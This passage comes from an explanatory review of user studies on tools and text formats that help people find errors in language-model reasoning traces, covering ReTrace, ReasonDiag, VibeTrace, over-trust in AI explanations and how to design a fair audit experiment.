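*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether layouts without dependency arrows make long traces easier to understand. In its tool, ReTrace, a language model groups the steps of a trace into phases, such as finding a first solution and checking it, and summarises each phase. Users can open a phase to read the original text. One layout shows the phases as nested boxes, and the other places them along a timeline.

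The researchers also built a node-link diagram but dropped it after a pilot with four experts. In dense traces, its links crossed, and it had no advantage over a layout that people could read from left to right or top to bottom.

In the main study, 18 people each read three traces, one as raw text and one in each layout. They rated the timeline easier to use than raw text and reported a lower workload with the boxes, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the two layouts. But neither layout helped them judge the model's answer more accurately. They got 17 of 18 judgements right with raw text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The time they took didn't differ significantly.

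ReTrace helped most when participants estimated how much of a trace the model had spent on checking. The median error was 14.6 percentage points with raw text and 0.3 with either ReTrace layout. However, both layouts displayed this share, so participants only had to read it off. They also wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy with ReTrace.

Felder and colleagues planted no errors in the reasoning, so their study provides little evidence about finding faulty steps. It does suggest that grouping and summaries can make a trace easier to follow, even without arrows.

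### How ReasonDiag checks a trace

Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag for traces with dozens to over a hundred steps. It first looks for errors automatically:

1. The tool splits the trace into sentences. GPT-5 labels the role of each one, such as planning or calculating, and filters out those that make no checkable claim.
2. GPT-5 identifies the earlier sentences that each remaining sentence relies on, using the method from PARC. Chen and colleagues call the result a premise tree, although one step can have several premises.
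3. Loki, an open-source fact-checking tool, searches the web for evidence for and against each factual claim. If the evidence conflicts or is missing, ReasonDiag flags the claim as an error.
4. GPT-5 translates each conclusion and its premises into logical formulas and then into code for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

The researchers illustrate this with the question of how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The first step of the trace dates the launch to 1992, and the second sets up the calculation 2025 − 1992. The telescope was launched in 1990, so the fact-check should reject the first step. A logic check should accept the second step because it follows from the stated year, even though the subtraction gives 33 instead of 35. The premise tree connects the two steps, which lets ReasonDiag mark the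 subtraction as valid in itself but affected by an earlier error.

To test with Z3 whether 33 follows from the premises, one would normally combine the premises with the opposite of the conclusion:

launch = 1992

elapsed = 2025 − launch

elapsed ≠ 33

No values satisfy all three lines, so the elapsed time must be 33. If the last line were "elapsed ≠ 30", the value 33 would satisfy them all, which shows that 30 does not follow.

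Chen and colleagues instead treat the result "unsatisfiable" as a sign of an error. That would make sense if Z3 tested whether the premises and the conclusion could be true together, but this weaker test would accept a conclusion that the premises neither imply nor rule out. The researchers say ReasonDiag catches unstated assumptions, but the published description therefore doesn't explain how. The check also depends on GPT-5 translating the sentences correctly.

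### Two diagrams of the same trace

ReasonDiag's overview is an arc diagram, with the steps arranged along a horizontal line in the order the model wrote them. Red arcs above the line lead from a wrong step to the later steps it affects, and grey arcs below it lead from expressions of doubt to the earlier steps they refer to.

The overview therefore shows revisions without treating them as premises. A red arc shows that an error affects a later step, and a grey arc shows which earlier step the model is reconsidering. Together they may look like a loop, even though they represent different relations.

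The second diagram groups the steps into sections with short summaries and draws lines between premises and conclusions. Users can follow these lines in either direction and click a flagged step to see the evidence against it.

In one session, a mathematics student examined a 97-step trace of an arithmetic problem. She started at the final answer, which had a red outline because it depended on an error, and followed the red path back to its start, where the model had planned to borrow from the thousands digit but had not reduced that digit. She also noticed several errors with no long red arcs, followed by steps in which the model expressed doubt. The text showed that the model had caught these errors and tried to correct them.

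### How often the flags are right

To test the automatic checks, Chen and colleagues had annotators label 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 traces. They compared ReasonDiag with two simpler methods in which GPT-5 looked for errors directly, using prompts from the BIG-Bench and DeltaBench benchmarks. The figures are averages across traces.

| Method | Wrong steps that it flagged (recall) | Flagged steps that were wrong (precision) | F1 |
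|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% | 0.386 |
| BIG-Bench prompt | 65.8% | 43.2% | 0.470 |
| DeltaBench prompt | 4.1% | 5.1% | 0.044 |

ReasonDiag found the most errors, but on average about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. Chen and colleagues accept this trade-off because users have to search the whole trace for a missed error but check only one extra step for a false alarm.

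That argument is weaker when false alarms spread. If ReasonDiag wrongly flags an early step, it may also flag every step that depends on it. These inherited flags made up 44% of all false alarms. One trace correctly claimed that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers, which are sums such as 1 + 2 + 3. For example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 = 21 − 6. The fact-checker found a related but different claim and treated it as a refutation, which led to an unbroken run of 18 flagged steps. The same trace had another run of 98 and only 150 checkable sentences in total, so the flags hardly narrowed the search.

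### Interviews without a control group

Chen and colleagues then interviewed 16 people with different academic backgrounds. After a guided introduction, each participant used ReasonDiag to examine two traces. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.25 on average for locating wrong steps and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. Some found the diagrams hard to read when many lines crossed, and one said "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

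The ReasonDiag paper states that the tool helps people find errors better than reading plain text. But the study had no plain-text group, and the paper does not report how many errors participants found. The interviews show that participants liked the tool and could use it to explain some errors, but not that it improved their accuracy.

### Separating the graph from the flags

Even a comparison with plain text would not show what ReasonDiag's graph contributes, because the tool also tells users which steps to suspect. A better experiment would include four groups. The table gives invented results for the share of errors each group locates:

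| | Text | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Without flags | 60% | 65% |
| With flags | 80% | 85% |

Here the graph adds 5 points and the flags add 20. Researchers who compared only unflagged text with a flagged graph would find a 25-point gain and might credit all of it to the graph. The graph may also help only when flags are present, because users can then follow a red path to its source. Detecting that would require all four groups, text and graph, each with and without flags.

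*From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's actions as a flow graph, and compares it with the agent's ordinary logs. ReasonDiag's evaluation lacks a plain control like this. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where it had failed and why, using VibeTrace for half the questions and the logs for the rest. They answered 95% correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the logs, and took an average of 44 seconds instead of 100. VibeTrace combines several features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph.

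VibeTrace also colours failed actions red and sizes each node by how long its action took. The improvement could come from these features, the layout or the arrows. VibeTrace's red marks are more reliable than ReasonDiag's in one respect, because they show actions that failed when the agent ran them, whereas ReasonDiag flags steps that its automatic checks classify as wrong.

### When a flag is wrong

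Chen and colleagues did not measure how false flags affect users, but experiments on fact-checking suggest that they can do harm. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports how accurately people judged claims with different kinds of help. The researchers separated claims that ChatGPT explained correctly from those it got wrong:

| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
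|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

People were less accurate with a wrong explanation from ChatGPT than with no help. Retrieved passages helped less than a correct explanation, but they did not cause the same drop in accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reports a similar pattern. People relied too much on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped them when the assistant was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. This benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful.

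The effect may depend on how strongly the display favours one answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the model's first choice was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong.

ReasonDiag shows its verdict first, as a red mark, and users must click to see the evidence. Showing the evidence first might reduce over-trust, although users would still need to judge whether it applies. In the triangular-number example, someone who knows little mathematics might accept the false refutation. The red marks on later steps would then look like further errors, even though they all came from the same mistake.

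## Whether plans, subproblems or plain text help people find errors

A model can also show the structure of a solution in words, by writing a plan before carrying it out or by splitting the question into smaller ones. As with graphs, the hope is that people find errors more easily when they can see how a solution is organised. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested this with 50 participants and six formats in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* Participants were best at locating errors and avoiding false alarms when they read plain step-by-step text.

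### Six versions of one solution

The researchers had GPT-5 solve school word problems, factual questions that combine several passages, and logic and arithmetic puzzles. For the baker who fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 18, the formats might look like this:

| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30 rolls, with little or no working |
| Plain steps | 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 − 18 = 30 |
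| Several attempts | Separate solutions, and how many of them agree on 30 |
| Plan | "Find the total, then subtract the sales", followed by the calculation |
| Subproblems | How many rolls did the baker make? 48. How many are left? 30. |
| Template | A general method for this type of problem, applied to the rolls |

Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats. They planted one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces from nine of these problems. Each participant looked for errors in all six formats of one problem, some of which contained a planted error.

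### Noticing an error and locating it

Participants noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of faulty traces, whatever the format. The formats differed much more in how often participants could name the faulty step. The first column of figures includes only the cases where a participant named a step, as the published localization scores do, and the second includes every faulty trace.

| Format | Right step, when they named one | Right step, all faulty traces | False alarms on correct traces |
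|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 58% | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plain steps | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 88% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Several attempts | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65% | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50% | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Subproblems | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73% | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Template | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44% | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

Lim and colleagues report no significance tests, but the counts allow a rough one. If plans and plain steps were equally good for locating errors, a gap as large as the one observed (21 of 22 with plain steps, 12 of 21 with plans) would occur about once in 250 experiments. A gap as large as the one in false alarms (2 of 26 with plain steps, 5 of 26 with plans) would occur by chance about two times in five. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that people locate errors less well in plans, but only weak evidence that plans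 cause more false alarms. Subproblems were not clearly worse than plain steps on either measure.

The planted errors may explain part of the result for plans. Participants who named the right step also chose the type of error from a list. With plain steps, 10 of 21 chose the right type, but with plans none of the 12 did. The errors in the plans may have been less clear than the others, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the type and position of an error can affect how people check. The format itself may also cause confusion, because a plan mentions each operation twice and a reader may mark the wrong mention.

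Seeing the same problem six times probably made the task easier too. After reading a correct version, a participant knew the answer and could spot a faulty version by its numbers, without following the reasoning. Lim and colleagues randomised the order, which spreads this advantage across the formats but doesn't remove it. They also planted errors in the factual questions only for subproblems and templates, so those two formats had a different mix of faulty traces from the rest.

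The traces averaged only about four steps. The researchers recruited participants through announcements in courses that one researcher taught, and they didn't screen for experience in checking AI output. The study gives reason not to assume that more visible structure helps, but none of its formats was drawn as a graph, so it can't show how well a graph would have worked.

### Little agreement about which steps matter

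On a separate problem, participants chose the step that led most directly to the answer and the step that introduced an important supporting fact, rule or check. Their agreement was low. Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure also used for *ReasoningFlow*, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the most direct step. For the supporting step, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.48, with subproblems at 0.05 and plain text at 0.07.

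*ReasoningFlow*'s annotators, who had designed their own scheme, agreed far more closely on their arrows. Untrained readers apparently don't see the same structure in even a four-step solution, so a graph could help by showing them the connections. But the low agreement may also come from the question they were asked, because several steps in one trace can introduce something important.

The participants' preferences predicted their results poorly, as they did with Graphionale's argument maps. Thirteen people found plans the most helpful format overall, 11 chose plain steps, and 11 chose subproblems. Sixteen said subproblems best helped them evaluate a solution critically, and 6 said plain steps did.

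### Arguments for and against an answer

Seeing a model's reasoning can also change how readily people believe an answer they can't check. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high school graduates, who knew the subjects but would rarely be able to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw different material beside the answers.

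| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments for and against the answer. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged, while the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both. These figures don't fully support the study's conclusion that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments for and against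 help people tell the two apart.

People shown arguments for and against an answer accepted about seven fewer of every hundred wrong answers than people shown a trace, but they also rejected about seven more of every hundred right ones. An auditor who considers a missed error worse than a false alarm would prefer the two-sided format. However, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

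An argument against an answer also doesn't necessarily identify an actual error. For one integral the model had solved correctly, the argument against the answer listed ways the calculation might have gone wrong, such as a slip in integration by parts, without showing that any had occurred. A reader would still have to check each one.

People also judged answers less accurately when they said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

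### Traces and overconfidence

Auditors who overestimate their own accuracy may stop checking too early. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people answered ten logic questions like those in the US law school admission test, with help from an AI assistant that got five right. They then estimated their own scores.

| | Answer only | Summary with answer | Full trace before answer |
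|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Actual score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Estimated score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |

All three groups overestimated their scores. Those who read full traces did so the most, because they answered fewer questions correctly without noticing, not because they gave higher estimates.

The full traces alone may not have caused this. They came from the open model gpt-oss-20b, while the other groups used GPT-5, whose full traces aren't available. The researchers chose questions on which the two models scored equally, but the models may still write differently or make different kinds of mistake. Readers of full traces also had to press a button to see the answer. Summaries and answers without summaries came from the same model, and neither scores nor overestimates differed reliably between those two groups.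 However, summaries raised trust in the AI from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale.

A more reliable finding is that people's estimates barely correlated with their scores, with a correlation between 0.07 and 0.10 in every group. An experiment on auditing tools therefore can't use auditors' confidence as a substitute for counting the errors they find.

One reason for the poor results may be that many participants relied on the AI for answers. By their own account, about 35% of those with full traces used it as their main source of answers, and only 21% formed their own answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. Among those with summaries, the shares were about 28% and 29%. Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking people for their own reasoning before showing them the model's.

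### When the reasoning appears

Designers can also choose when to reveal the reasoning. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people six factual questions each, with an AI answer and the reasoning behind it. One group saw the reasoning at once, another after a short delay, and a third only if they pressed a button. The groups accepted 89%, 95% and 88% of the answers, respectively, and the timing had no significant effect on acceptance, confidence or trust. With 22 or 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also didn't vary the layout, so it doesn't show whether a graph and plain text would give the same results.

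The content of the reasoning did affect acceptance, which fell from 94% to 86% when a flaw was planted. Acceptance varied at least as much with a closing sentence about how sure the model was, from 96% when it sounded certain to 84% when it sounded hesitant. Confident wording could therefore hide a flaw, or hesitant wording could make a sound argument look weak, so researchers comparing formats should keep this wording the same.

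Whether people accepted the AI's answer is a poor measure of whether they found errors here, because the answer stayed the same when the reasoning was flawed. In one example, the AI correctly answered that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its flawed reasoning began by placing Miami in California. Someone who noticed this mistake could still reasonably accept the answer.

### What a fair test of a graph needs

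A fair test would show the same steps and dependencies to one group of auditors as a graph and to another as plain text, with notes such as "step 5 uses steps 3 and 4." Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so their traces also differed in wording and detail. Graphionale avoided much of this problem by generating the text from the map. Each auditor should also see a given trace only once, so that nobody can find an error by comparing versions.

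The test needs enough correct traces to measure false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 traces contain an error and the rates from Lim and colleagues hold. Auditors would notice about nine of the ten errors with either plain steps or subproblems. But they would raise about 7 false alarms with plain steps and 19 with subproblems, which would more than double the time wasted on correct traces.

Some traces should combine a right answer with a wrong step, because an auditor can't catch that kind of error by checking the answer. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without planting any errors. They judged that 83 had a wrong answer and another 24 had a right answer but an error in the reasoning.

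Their work also shows how hard it is to score localization on real errors. In a pilot, six annotators marked 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step where the first error occurred, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. Annotators disagreed mostly about exploratory reasoning, in which a model tries an approach and drops it. Yeadon and colleagues decided to count false claims made along the way as errors, but not the attempt at an unsuitable approach itself.

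Researchers would need to settle such rules before the experiment. By this definition, the baker's "4 × 12 = 46" is the first error even if the model corrects it two steps later, but an auditor looking for the cause of a wrong answer might reasonably ignore it. Researchers could record both the first false step and the step responsible for the wrong answer, and give partial credit for choosing a neighbouring step.

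Results from four-step traces are weak evidence about the long traces that most need a tool. Felder and colleagues cite an average of more than 15,000 tokens for a small reasoning model on mathematics questions. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which covers agents that search for information, reports that failed runs average 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, which would take more than three hours to read at an ordinary speed. The annotators in that project had Claude Opus 4.6 suggest where the errors might be, then checked and corrected its suggestions. This makes labelling practical, but annotators may overlook errors that the model didn't suggest, and a test that used their labels could count an auditor's correct report of such an error as a false alarm. With traces this long, the test should also limit the auditors' time, because a graph may help mainly by showing them what to read first.

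The auditors should know the subject, have equal practice with their format, and have access to their usual tools. Some of the experienced users whom Chen and colleagues surveyed checked steps by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew. Palod and colleagues chose people who couldn't verify the answers, which isolates the persuasive effect of an explanation but leaves out much of an auditor's work.

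Finally, the test has to be large. iGraph's lead over interactive text in locating errors was only about six points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, researchers would need about 650 judgments of faulty traces in each format, even if every judgment were independent. Lim and colleagues had between 24 and 46. At an hour per trace, each format would take 650 hours of expert time. Researchers would need fewer judgments if every auditor used both formats, on different traces, because differences in skill between auditors would then matter less.
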